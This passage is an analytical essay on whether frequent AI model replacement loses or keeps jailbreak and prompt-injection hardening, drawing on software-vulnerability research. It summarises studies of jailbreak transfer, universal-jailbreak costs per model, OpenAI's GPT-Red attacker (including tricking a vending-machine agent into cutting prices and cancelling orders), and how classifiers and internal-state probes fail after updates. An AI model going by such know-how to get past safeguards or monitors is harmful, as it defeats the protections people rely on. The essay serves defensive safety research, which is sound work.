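In 77% of cases, the first vulnerability found in a release also affected an earlier version. It had gone unnoticed in code that attackers already had, where easy flaws would have come to light. The median ratio was almost twice as high when the first vulnerability was in new code as when it was in old code. Clark and colleagues conclude that, early in a release's life, attackers' familiarity with a program matters more than the quality of its code. On this account, reusing old code gives attackers a head start, although programmers tend to regard code that has survived years of use as the safest to reuse.

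The explanation does not fit one result well. Among releases whose first vulnerability was in old code, 62% still had a positive honeymoon, even though attackers had already had at least one whole version in which to study that code. Clark and colleagues suggest other explanations: finding one flaw may help people find similar ones, tools built for the first may work on the second, and news of the first may attract more attackers. Each of these would raise the ratio by shortening the second wait, even if new programs were not hard to attack. Popularity may also matter. When *Security Vulnerabilities of Legacy Code* (Schneier, 2013) drew attention to the study, a reader objected that older software has had time to gain users, which makes it more worth attacking.

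### Firefox on a six-week cycle

Four years later, in *Moving Targets* (2014), Clark, Collis and colleagues tested the idea on Mozilla's Firefox browser. In June 2011, Mozilla began releasing a new version every six weeks, and each version changed about 10% of the code. Mozilla also maintained extended-support versions for organisations that wanted stability, which stayed the same for about a year except for security fixes. The researchers could therefore compare fast-changing and slow-changing versions of the same program.

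People reported 465 vulnerabilities in the fast-changing versions and 420 in the extended-support versions over the same period. All but 45 of the 465 affected both, and only 5 of those 45 came from code that was new in the current version. If new code were an easy target, the fast-changing versions should have had many more vulnerabilities than the extended-support ones.

On average, about 3% of the vulnerabilities affecting a rapid-release version were found in its new code while that version was current. Most of the code was old, but if reports had been spread evenly, roughly 10% would have concerned the new code, so it produced about a third of its share. Another figure in the paper suggests a short honeymoon. About 16% of the 617 vulnerabilities in the study originated in rapid-release code, and people reported 41.5% of these while the version that introduced them was still current,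 which usually means within six weeks. The true share is probably lower, because the study ended too soon to include flaws that took years to find.

Reports of flaws in Firefox as a whole rose from an average of 22 every six weeks before the change to 30 afterwards, though the number varied widely. Clark and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the new code, since most of the reported flaws were in older code.

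Attackers' unfamiliarity is only one possible reason why the new code did so well. The code may also have had fewer flaws. *Rapid releases and security*, a blog post about Mozilla's change, argues that developers felt less pressure to rush in unfinished features, and that security reviews took place earlier and more consistently. However, *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mantyla, Khomh and colleagues, 2013) cites early research in which rapid releases fixed a smaller proportion of reported bugs, and notes that they leave less time for testing. Firefox also kept about nine tenths of its code in each release, so its experience is a poor guide to replacing everything at once.

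### How a honeymoon fits with falling report rates

The decline in reports about OpenBSD's old code looks like evidence against a honeymoon. But Ozment and Schechter followed a fixed body of code for seven and a half years, while the honeymoon study covers only the first few reports after each release. Both patterns can occur in the same program, because

reports in a period = flaws left × share of those flaws that people find in the period.

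Repair reduces the number of flaws left. Familiarity raises the share that people find.

Suppose a program starts with 100 flaws. In the first six months, people who are new to the code find 4% of them, and in each later six-month period they find 12% of those that remain. They would report about 4 flaws in the first period, then 12, 10, 9, 8 and so on. The first year would look like a honeymoon if studied alone, and the next decade would show a steady decline. OpenBSD's record broadly fits this pattern, with few reports about the old code at first, more in the third year and fewer later.

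With these invented numbers, the case for newness could also be strong. If the developer kept the program, reports would take five years to fall below four per six months. If the developer instead replaced the whole program every six months with code as flawed and unfamiliar as the original was at release, there would be four reports per six months from the start.

The result depends on each replacement being as unfamiliar to attackers as the first version was. If their skills carry over, they find 12% of the new program's flaws straight away, and the developer receives 12 reports every six months indefinitely. That is worse than keeping the old program, because the number of reports never falls. So the argument that a new AI model starts with an advantage depends on how much of an attacker's skill carries over from one model to the next.

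### When known attacks still work

Some software releases had no honeymoon because they still contained a vulnerability that was already public, so a known attack could work from the first day. Windows 7, for example, was vulnerable on its release day to several viruses written for Windows XP. Clark and colleagues found that 21% of first vulnerabilities were of this kind. Including them cut the median honeymoon from 110 days to 83 and the median ratio from 1.54 to 1.0, which means that the typical release no longer has a honeymoon by their definition.

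In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured what an attacker loses when a developer trains a new base model. They used 25 collections of training data, with three small base models from separate training runs for each collection. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automated judge recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

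| What the two models share, besides safety training | Correlation between their failure rates, prompt by prompt | Chance that a prompt that reliably works on one also reliably works on the other | Success of one model's most effective tenth of prompts on the other, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| The same data, separate training runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
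| Neither data nor training run | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

(A prompt "reliably works" if the model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten.)

A new training run changes which attacks work. Out of 91 attack templates, the same one was best against both models in 67% of pairs with the same base model, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. Chang and colleagues therefore suggest that a new training run may need its own red-teaming. But an attacker doesn't need to know which template is best. If they took the most effective tenth of their prompts to a model with a new base and different data, those prompts would work only about 8% less often. On this evidence, a new base model alone gives a developer very little initial advantage over attackers.

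These models were tiny by current standards, with at most a billion parameters. The judge also missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 53%, but a check of them suggested 28%. Most importantly, every model had the same kind of safety training, whereas the developer of a real successor usually revises that training and may include attacks that worked on the old model. This may be why the study of four Gemma generations, which differed in more than their training runs, found that far fewer attacks carried over from one generation to another. If revised safety training does explain the difference, any protection a new model has against old attacks comes largely from post-training.

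### Why attacks carry over

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for what two models must have in common for an attack to work on both. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on 20 downloadable models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents text internally. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the researchers found which other prompts had the closest lists in each model, then calculated how much these sets of prompts overlapped between each pair of models.

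The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar models shared weaknesses too, but no very similar pair had weak transfer. Angell and colleagues then trained some models to imitate others' answers to harmless prompts. This made the models more similar, and attacks designed using the imitator worked better on the original. Similarity therefore seems to be a cause of transfer.

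A new model from the same company, trained on much of the same data, will probably resemble its predecessor in this way even if all its weights are new. Because jailbreaks can transfer between models, attackers can also start preparing before a model comes out by practising on models they can download. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, covers jailbreaks that a researcher found on small downloadable models and that worked directly on leading commercial ones.

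### Public techniques on current models

In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, tried such attacks on four leading models (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They took most of their techniques from papers, code and online forums. They rewrote the prompts because they expected companies to have patched the exact wording of popular attacks, while "what transfers is the underlying mechanism". They also set each attack in advance and did not adjust it to the model's replies, so they did not need to study the particular model.

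The team tried 1,000 random combinations of techniques and 500 that experts put together. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
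|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

If a known kind of attack costs $58 to adapt, having to find a new preferred attack for each model hardly slows attackers down. However, the tests took place after release. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly five months old, and some of the public techniques may have come from people who had practised on it.

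Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every combination, but so did the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so newness is probably not the reason. Grok 4.5 blocked the biological jailbreaks that experts had found for the older Grok 4.3, but it was vulnerable to at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four areas. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of safeguards, including safety classifiers, and say that other companies already use such defences. A developer can often carry these over to the next model.

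*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates were generally lower on newer models, which the paper attributes to better safety training. Newer models therefore have some advantage over attackers, but it comes from what developers learned from earlier attacks, and replacing the model alone would not produce it.

### How long a first jailbreak takes

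Nobody appears to have repeated Clark and colleagues' software study for language models, which would mean recording the release dates of hundreds of models and the date of the first successful attack on each, under one definition. The closest substitute is a record of how long experts need to find a jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests safeguards in partnership with leading AI companies, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tried.

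The report compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, so that model started with no advantage over attackers who knew the weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new attack. In both cases the goal was to get answers about biological misuse, which companies guard against especially well.

Seven hours is still much less than 110 days, but AISI counted hours of expert work, while the honeymoon study counted calendar days, including days when nobody was looking. A model could go unbroken for weeks after release simply because no skilled person had spent a day on it. The seven hours also include the time it took to invent an attack, which might work much faster on the next model.

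In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the institute's red team, calls the time needed to break a model's safeguards "a pretty rough metric". For one model, the team needed about five hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes to break those against other kinds of harmful request. Breaking the latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Newness explains neither gap, because the first is within a single model and the second is between models that were all recent. Davies attributes the improvements mainly to the effort companies put into particular defences.

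### Press reports of quick jailbreaks

News stories often leave it unclear what they count as breaking a model, though they can give the impression that somebody breaks every new one within days. In June 2026, just after the launch of Claude Fable 5, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

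An unpublished paper claimed to describe a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which led the US government to impose export controls on the model and Anthropic to suspend access to it. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who read the paper, argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. Fortune reported that she also denied the technique got around the safeguards at all, since defenders need a model that can repair flaws in code. Anthropic nevertheless added a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Whether somebody jailbroke Fable 5 within three days of its launch depends on the definition of a jailbreak.

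Anthropic has since proposed a five-level scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The company said no common standard exists, SecurityBrief UK reported. Severity matters because Anthropic blocks many harmless cybersecurity requests to leave a margin of safety, so someone who gets past the classifier may obtain nothing dangerous.

Davies explains how a model can look weak on social media and strong in its developer's test results. A post may show one harmful answer on a subject the developer defends lightly, while the test results may cover the few subjects it defends most heavily. News reports also rarely mention people who tried and failed to get past a model's safeguards. CyberScoop reported that red-teamers had spent 1,000 hours testing Fable 5 before its release, but a reader who knows only that somebody later claimed success cannot tell how many others tried, or for how long.

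## The view that frequent releases keep the gains and add to them

If newer models' advantage over attackers comes mainly from what developers learned by attacking older ones, much of the hardening must be stored outside the old weights. It could be in the data and tools developers use in post-training, the old attacks they replay on each version, or the filters around the model. A developer that keeps all of these can apply them to the next model and add what it learned from the last one. On this view, the third premise of the argument from ageing code, that the repairs were in the part the developer replaced, is false.

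However, the stored material hardens a new model only if somebody applies it, and some of it fits that model badly.

### Brockman's case for small steps

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expressed an early version of this view in an April 2023 statement that Willison quoted. Brockman was worried about unnoticed prediction errors, and proposed exposing AI to real use early and often while its developers are still improving it. They could release "a continuum of incrementally-better AIs", such as successive checkpoints (saved versions) of one training run, instead of the infrequent large upgrades OpenAI had made until then.

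Brockman's argument was about surprises, but it extends easily to repairs, which he did not mention. If two versions differ only slightly, most of what a red team learned about the first will hold for the second, and the team can concentrate on the differences. The experiment by Chang and colleagues also suggests this, since models that shared a base model failed on nearly the same prompts.

The argument fits point releases much better than new base models. A company that trains a new base model every few months makes large upgrades at short intervals, which is neither of the options Brockman compared.

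Serge Toarca, the chief executive of ParseHub, questioned how OpenAI would align models that it tested only by their outputs, Analytics India Magazine reported. Frequent contact with real users reveals only the failures that somebody notices. Brockman still wants OpenAI to build more capable models, but OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he wrote with Sam Altman in November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

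### How GPT-Red works

OpenAI carries hardening forward partly by keeping an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published on 15 July, describes a language model that the company trained to attack other models and does not release. GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which an attacker and a varied group of defender models train at the same time:

1. OpenAI builds a large set of realistic scenarios. Each one specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or part of a web page, and what counts as a successful attack.
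2. GPT-Red sends an attack, observes how the defender responds, and tries again.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it gains nothing by refusing to do any work.
4. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red can earn rewards only by finding stronger and more varied attacks.
5. After this training, GPT-Red generates prompt injections, which OpenAI uses to train its next production model.

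The production model was GPT-5.6. OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.3. Training GPT-Red took about as much compute as some of the company's largest post-training runs.

OpenAI had also built an automated attacker for ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that this attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In response, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a retrained model and strengthened the safeguards around it.

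OpenAI says such retraining "burns in" resistance to the new attacks. If it later switches to a new base model, it can train that model against the attacker and attacks it already has. OpenAI builds its automated attackers from its most capable language models, so a better base model may also produce a better attacker.

### Results from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers by recreating a published prompt-injection challenge in which both attacked GPT-5.1. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the challenge's scenarios and the humans in 13%. OpenAI does not state how many attempts each side made, so GPT-Red may have been more persistent as well as more skilful. Either way, in at least 71% of the scenarios, GPT-Red found a weakness in GPT-5.1 that the humans had missed.

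GPT-Red also succeeded against a deployed AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and to cancel another customer's order.

These results measure the attacker. For the hardening of GPT-5.6 Sol, the version that OpenAI tested, there are three main figures:

| Test | Earlier model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
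|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injection | Best production model of four months earlier | One sixth as many failures |
| One class of direct prompt injection, found by an early version of GPT-Red | GPT-5.1: success rates of 95% and more | Under 10% |
| GPT-Red's own direct prompt injections | No figure given | 0.05% |

OpenAI distinguishes direct prompt injections from indirect ones, which reach the model through web pages, tools and similar material. It does not define direct injections, but the term usually means that the attacker's text goes straight into the prompt. OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5.6 had become harder to attack only because it did less, and reports that its ordinary capabilities were unaffected.

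The figure of 0.05% is the most striking but the least informative, because GPT-Red supplied both the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on and the attacks in the test. OpenAI ran the test in scenarios held back from training, so the model could not pass by remembering particular cases. But it had still had a great deal of practice against this attacker, and it could do this well against GPT-Red while being no better than before at resisting other attackers.

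The sixfold improvement is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not name the older model or give the two failure rates. Falls from 60% to 10% and from 0.6% to 0.1% are both sixfold, but they would mean very different things to a user.

The fall from 95% to under 10% is better evidence. It compares two named models on the same type of attack, and the rate fell as one would expect if OpenAI had kept a finding and used it in later training. But the comparison covers only one type of attack, which OpenAI chose to report, and a rate just under 10% still leaves considerable risk when attackers can try repeatedly.

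None of the three figures isolates GPT-Red's contribution, because OpenAI reports no results for a GPT-5.6 trained without it. Other changes in training might have made GPT-5.6 resist more attacks anyway. Outside tests that run identical attacks on successive versions avoid the shared-attacker problem, but they don't isolate GPT-Red's contribution either.

The figures also cover only prompt injection. OpenAI searches for jailbreaks separately. In the system card for GPT-5.6, it reports spending more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It also reproduces jailbreaks that people report, fixes the weaknesses and tests again. The GPU hours don't measure how much harder the model became to jailbreak.

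An automated attacker also becomes less useful as models get better at resisting it. GPT-Red could break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5, but only one in 2,000 of its direct prompt injections works on GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks that almost never succeed are of little use for training the next model, so OpenAI needs a stronger attacker and plans to train one. It also has to build new scenarios when a product gains new abilities. GPT-Red did well in some unfamiliar settings, but OpenAI can't assume it will do well in all of them.

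### Replaying old attacks

Maintaining a suite of stored attacks costs less than retaining a red-teamer. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how the company builds such a suite. After a red-teaming campaign, staff decide whether each example violates an existing policy or calls for a new one. They then check the quality of the data and turn it into automated tests that they can repeat on future versions of the model.

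Frequent releases make this automation more important. OpenAI said in an update to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, that it could now improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". It had therefore built a growing set of automated tests to keep up, while experts still did slower "deep dives" to check that the tests measured the right things.

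If a new model has lost a repair, it fails the matching test in the suite, and the developer can train it on that attack again before release. This answers part of the worry about replacement, because a developer that reruns the tests and acts on the results can restore repairs that are missing from the new weights.

Rerunning a test is not always simple. A tester can resend a single prompt unchanged, but a multi-turn attack depends on the model's replies, and a new model may reply differently. The automated judge may also need checking, because it could misclassify the new model's refusals if they are worded differently.

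Suites also become less useful as developers train models on the stored attacks. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a good model from a better one. The company would still detect a regression on the attacks in those tests, but would learn little about new attacks.

New features create a different gap. Suppose the theatre whose chatbot must not reveal the murderer now lets the chatbot change bookings. All the stored attacks are attempts to extract the murderer's name, and none tests whether a line hidden in an email can make the chatbot cancel somebody's seats. The chatbot could pass every old test even if the new feature has introduced its worst weakness. OpenAI acknowledged the general problem, writing that the agent in Atlas "expands the security threat surface",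 and it does not expect anyone to ever fully solve prompt injection.

### Classifiers that read text

A safety classifier that reads only text can screen the output of any model that writes text. Anthropic has published the most detail about how it builds and rebuilds such classifiers. Its researchers write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with, and use it to generate the classifier's training examples. The rules do not depend on any particular model's weights. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak but refused many harmless requests.

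According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased computing costs by 23.7%. Further testing revealed two broad types of attack that they handled badly, partly because they checked requests and replies separately. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single one that checks each reply together with the request.

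*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how red-teamers attacked successive versions, trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| Classifier system | Models behind the classifiers | Main model it protected | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
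|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | Claude Haiku 3.5 and a smaller internal model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | A small internal model and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |

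The main model changed from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 between the first and second systems. Cunningham and colleagues compared the two systems anyway, because earlier work at Anthropic had found that the classifier matters most to the system's robustness. If that is right, a developer can replace the main model behind a good classifier and lose little protection in the areas the classifier covers.

Between the second and third systems, Anthropic kept the main model and retrained the classifiers from newer models. The rate of vulnerabilities hardly changed, even though the classifiers had new weights. Anthropic had trained them with its standard method, which suggests that the rules and the data preserved the hardening.

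This evidence is only suggestive. At the first system's rate, 226,000 queries would have revealed about four vulnerabilities, so finding two could easily be luck. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards for the third test. And expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the third system, though they needed automated tools and substantial effort.

Some work has to be repeated with each change. Cunningham and colleagues had to reset the score at which a classifier raises an alarm, so that the new versions would not flag too many ordinary conversations. A developer also has to extend the rules when a model becomes dangerous in a new field, because a classifier trained to spot questions about nerve agents will not necessarily recognise a cyberattack.

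A classifier that works as well as before may not be good enough for a more capable model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and that it therefore needed stronger safeguards. Missing one attack in a hundred matters more when the model can break into well-protected systems.

A company can find out how much of its protection lies outside the model's weights by testing with some layers switched off. OpenAI allowed this when the UK's AI Security Institute attacked its safeguards against biological misuse. The institute probed prototype systems, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tried again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists alignment of the model, sandboxing (confining it to a restricted environment), blocking safeguards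 and monitoring. Only alignment depends mainly on the model's weights, so the company could keep much of the rest when it replaces the model.

### Classifiers that read the model's internal state

Companies have recently adopted probes, which are small classifiers that need much less computation but are harder to carry over to a new model. A probe checks for signs of harm in the lists of numbers the main model uses to represent text. The main model already computes these numbers, so running a probe adds almost no computation.

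Anthropic's newest system uses a probe to screen all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a combination of a probe and a text classifier. The system adds only about 1% to the computing required, and it refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts, Anthropic found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

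Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probes did about as well as a full language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones until the researchers redesigned them. A probe that worked on one version of a model could therefore miss attacks on a new version that accepts much longer inputs. The redesigned probes also did little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

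A new base model represents text with different numbers, so a developer normally has to train a new probe for it. The developer can reuse the old probe's labelled examples, but perhaps not the probe. Text classifiers are easier to reuse but cost more to run, so a company that releases models frequently has to weigh that extra cost against the work of retraining probes.

Updates that keep the base model can also damage a probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small downloadable models, then modified the models in twelve ways without changing the probes. Duan measured how reliably each probe scored the prompts it should flag above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run caused a big drop in only 1% to 3% of cases, while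 further training did so in 43% to 54%.

The damage depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all the updates, probes for private information had a big drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Duan fixed this by realigning the updated model's internal numbers with the old model's, using examples that nobody had to label, and this worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

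A probe can also fail in a way this measure doesn't detect. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe to raise an alarm on 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated public version. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in one it fell by at least half, which made the filter more permissive than intended. In the worst case the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the probe could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well as before.

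In the nine comparisons of the study's first phase, Shire and Kim brought false alarms back to the intended level by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts. A developer that had kept such prompts could do the same between two releases, but one that carried the probe over without resetting the threshold might block about one harmless request in seven. Resetting the threshold doesn't show how many harmful prompts the probe still catches. To measure that, the developer needs labelled harmful prompts, which it may have from earlier red-teaming.

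Researchers are trying to make the probes themselves reusable across models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes that describe a model's internal state by comparing it with reference points. If those comparisons stay similar from one model to the next, a developer could reuse the probe even though the numbers that make up the internal state have changed.

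## Whether repairs use up a model's weaknesses

Carrying old repairs over to a new model is worth the effort only if they made the old model harder to attack. Suppose a model has 20 weaknesses and its developer repairs 15, leaving attackers five to find. A replacement that loses the repairs exposes users to all 20 again. But if the model has 20,000 weaknesses, the 15 repairs barely make it harder to attack, so losing them makes almost no difference.

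### Sparse or dense

Security specialists have argued for more than twenty years about whether repairs use up the weaknesses in ordinary software, usually by asking whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2014) took up the question in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* because of a dispute over whether the US government should keep the flaws it discovers secret, for attacks on other countries, or tell the software's makers. If vulnerabilities are sparse, every repair removes one that an adversary might have used, and defenders can eventually fix most of them. If they are dense, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, so repairing the flaws the Americans find hardly hinders the Chinese.

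Schneier thought vulnerabilities were probably plentiful but still wanted the government to get nearly all the ones it found fixed. Some flaws are much easier to find than others, so tools and habits that remove the easy ones improve security greatly. People also tend to find the same flaw at about the same time. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. Such coincidences suggest that people can find only a small fraction of the existing flaws at any given time.

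In *The Undiscovered*, the security researcher Dan Geer (2015) proposed estimating the supply of vulnerabilities the way biologists count frogs. Biologists might catch 41 frogs in a pond, mark them and release them. If they catch 62 a week later and six are marked, the pond holds roughly 41 × 62 / 6, or about 424 frogs. Geer prefers a corrected formula that gives 377. In software, independent teams would test the same program, and the flaws they found in common would correspond to the marked frogs in the second catch. Geer knew of nobody who had tried this with undiscovered vulnerabilities.

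Two red teams could try this method on a language model. If one found 40 successful attacks and the other 50, with 10 in common, they would estimate 200 in total. But they would first have to agree on when two attacks count as the same. Differently worded prompts may exploit the same weakness, so teams that counted each wording separately would find almost no overlap and conclude that the model's weaknesses were practically endless.

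Geer also suggested looking at a program's record of patches. A steady flow over many years might mean that its flaws are too dense for repairs to reduce. He asked whether, in that case, it would be better to skip patching and release software fast enough to make it a moving target. Geer believed that vulnerabilities were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all and have them fixed. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues the opposite, that any modern software in use always contains more undiscovered vulnerabilities. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) takes a middle position, that flaws are sparse within a well-studied program such as Chrome, but the world has an enormous amount of code, and it changes fast. If AI models are like software in this way, a developer could make real progress on fixing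 a model it keeps, but would add unstudied material each time it replaced one.

Mozilla gave the most optimistic recent answer in April 2026, when *The zero-days are numbered* announced that one Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all. But two Firefox versions earlier, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to only 22 security fixes. A lull after those fixes would have been poor evidence that Firefox had few vulnerabilities left.

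Mozilla's reason for optimism also applies poorly to language models. Programmers build Firefox in modules so that people can reason about whether each is correct, and Mozilla has not seen AI find a flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. A language model's weights are not designed in parts that people can check one by one.

The security specialist Dave Aitel argues that software vulnerabilities are common but few people can turn them into working attacks (reported in Geer, 2019). This shortage gives software a further protection that models lack, because a jailbreak is already a working attack.

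### How quickly discoveries slow down

A program's flaws need not be either few or endless. They may simply get harder to find. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, describe this with a power law:

*R* = *C* · *t*^(−*α*)

*R* is the number of new vulnerabilities found per week after *t* weeks of searching, *C* is the initial rate, and *α* determines how fast the rate falls. Both *C* and *α* depend on the tester as well as the program. Based on earlier experiments, Lohn and Jackson take *α* to be about 0.4 for a crowd of bounty hunters, who report flaws in the hope of payment, and between 2 and 4 for simple automated testing with random inputs.

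The table sets *C* at 10 for both, to show the effect of *α* alone. (Lohn and Jackson's own estimates of *C* are about 6 for the bounty hunters and 85.5 for the automated tool.)

| | Bounty hunters (*α* = 0.4) | Simple automated testing (*α* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| New vulnerabilities per week at week 1 | 10 | 10 |
| At week 10 | 4 | 0.1 |
| At week 52 | 2 | 0.004 |
| Total found from week 1 to week 52 | 162 | 9.8 |
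| Total found in the following year | 92 | 0.1 |

With *α* = 2, the tool has by week 10 found nine of the ten vulnerabilities it will ever find. A short wait before release therefore gives most of the benefit, and extending it adds almost nothing. A developer can cut the wait to less than ten weeks by running the same tests on more machines at once. If a replacement model brings back flaws of the kind such a tool finds, the developer can remove most of them again before release.

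After a year, bounty hunters still find two vulnerabilities a week. The rate has fallen by four fifths, but most of the fall came in the first ten weeks, and the rate only halved over the next 42. If the developer replaced the program every ten weeks and each replacement restarted the search from week 1, the hunters would find about 5.5 vulnerabilities a week indefinitely. They would find about 1.8 a week in the second year of a program that the developer kept. Frequent replacement would therefore discard much of the progress, even though the supply of flaws never runs out.

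The total number of discoveries approaches a ceiling if *α* is above 1 and keeps growing if *α* is below 1. Every real program has a finite number of flaws, but Lohn and Jackson see no sign that human searchers are close to finding them all.

The ceiling applies to one tester only. A high *α* can mean that the tester finds some kinds of flaw easily and misses others, so a tool may stop finding flaws while the program still has plenty. GPT-Red's failures against GPT-5.6 therefore may not mean that GPT-5.6 has few flaws left. Lohn and Jackson also consider an AI tester whose *α* is a tenth of the human value. After a year, it would still be finding flaws at 85% of its initial rate. They warn that such tools could keep flooding defenders with new vulnerabilities without exhausting the supply.

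### Repair rates at Mozilla and Apache

Economic models of security usually assume diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of effort adds less protection. If that holds for vulnerabilities, repairs should become rarer as fewer vulnerabilities remain. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked for this decline by matching vulnerability reports to the code changes that fixed them. They matched 292 reports about Mozilla's software, 66 about the Apache web server and 21 about Tomcat, another Apache server program.

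Mozilla's repairs fell from about 1.4 a day in 2007 to fewer than 0.1, probably because its programmers were moving their work to a new code repository, and changes of every kind became rare in the old one. The web server's repair rate peaked in 2005 and was roughly constant from 2007, while Tomcat's rose. The time between repairs showed no significant trend in any of the three projects, and Neuhaus and Plattner concluded that easily fixable vulnerabilities were not running out.

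By Geer's reasoning, such a steady flow suggests that flaws are dense. However, the study counted repairs to both new and old code, whereas OpenBSD's declining reports concerned old code alone. Old code could have been getting safer in all three projects while programmers added flaws in new code. At Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people making repairs also rose and fell closely with the number of repairs, so it is hard to tell whether a high number of repairs reflects many flaws or many programmers. For Tomcat, 21 reports are too few to establish much.

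The history of Firefox 2 gives some support to replacement. Mozilla's busiest period of repair came during the life of that version, and later versions kept almost none of its code. Neuhaus and Plattner infer that something in its architecture made it inherently unsafe. If they are right, Mozilla discarded two years of repairs but lost little, because the design would have kept producing flaws.

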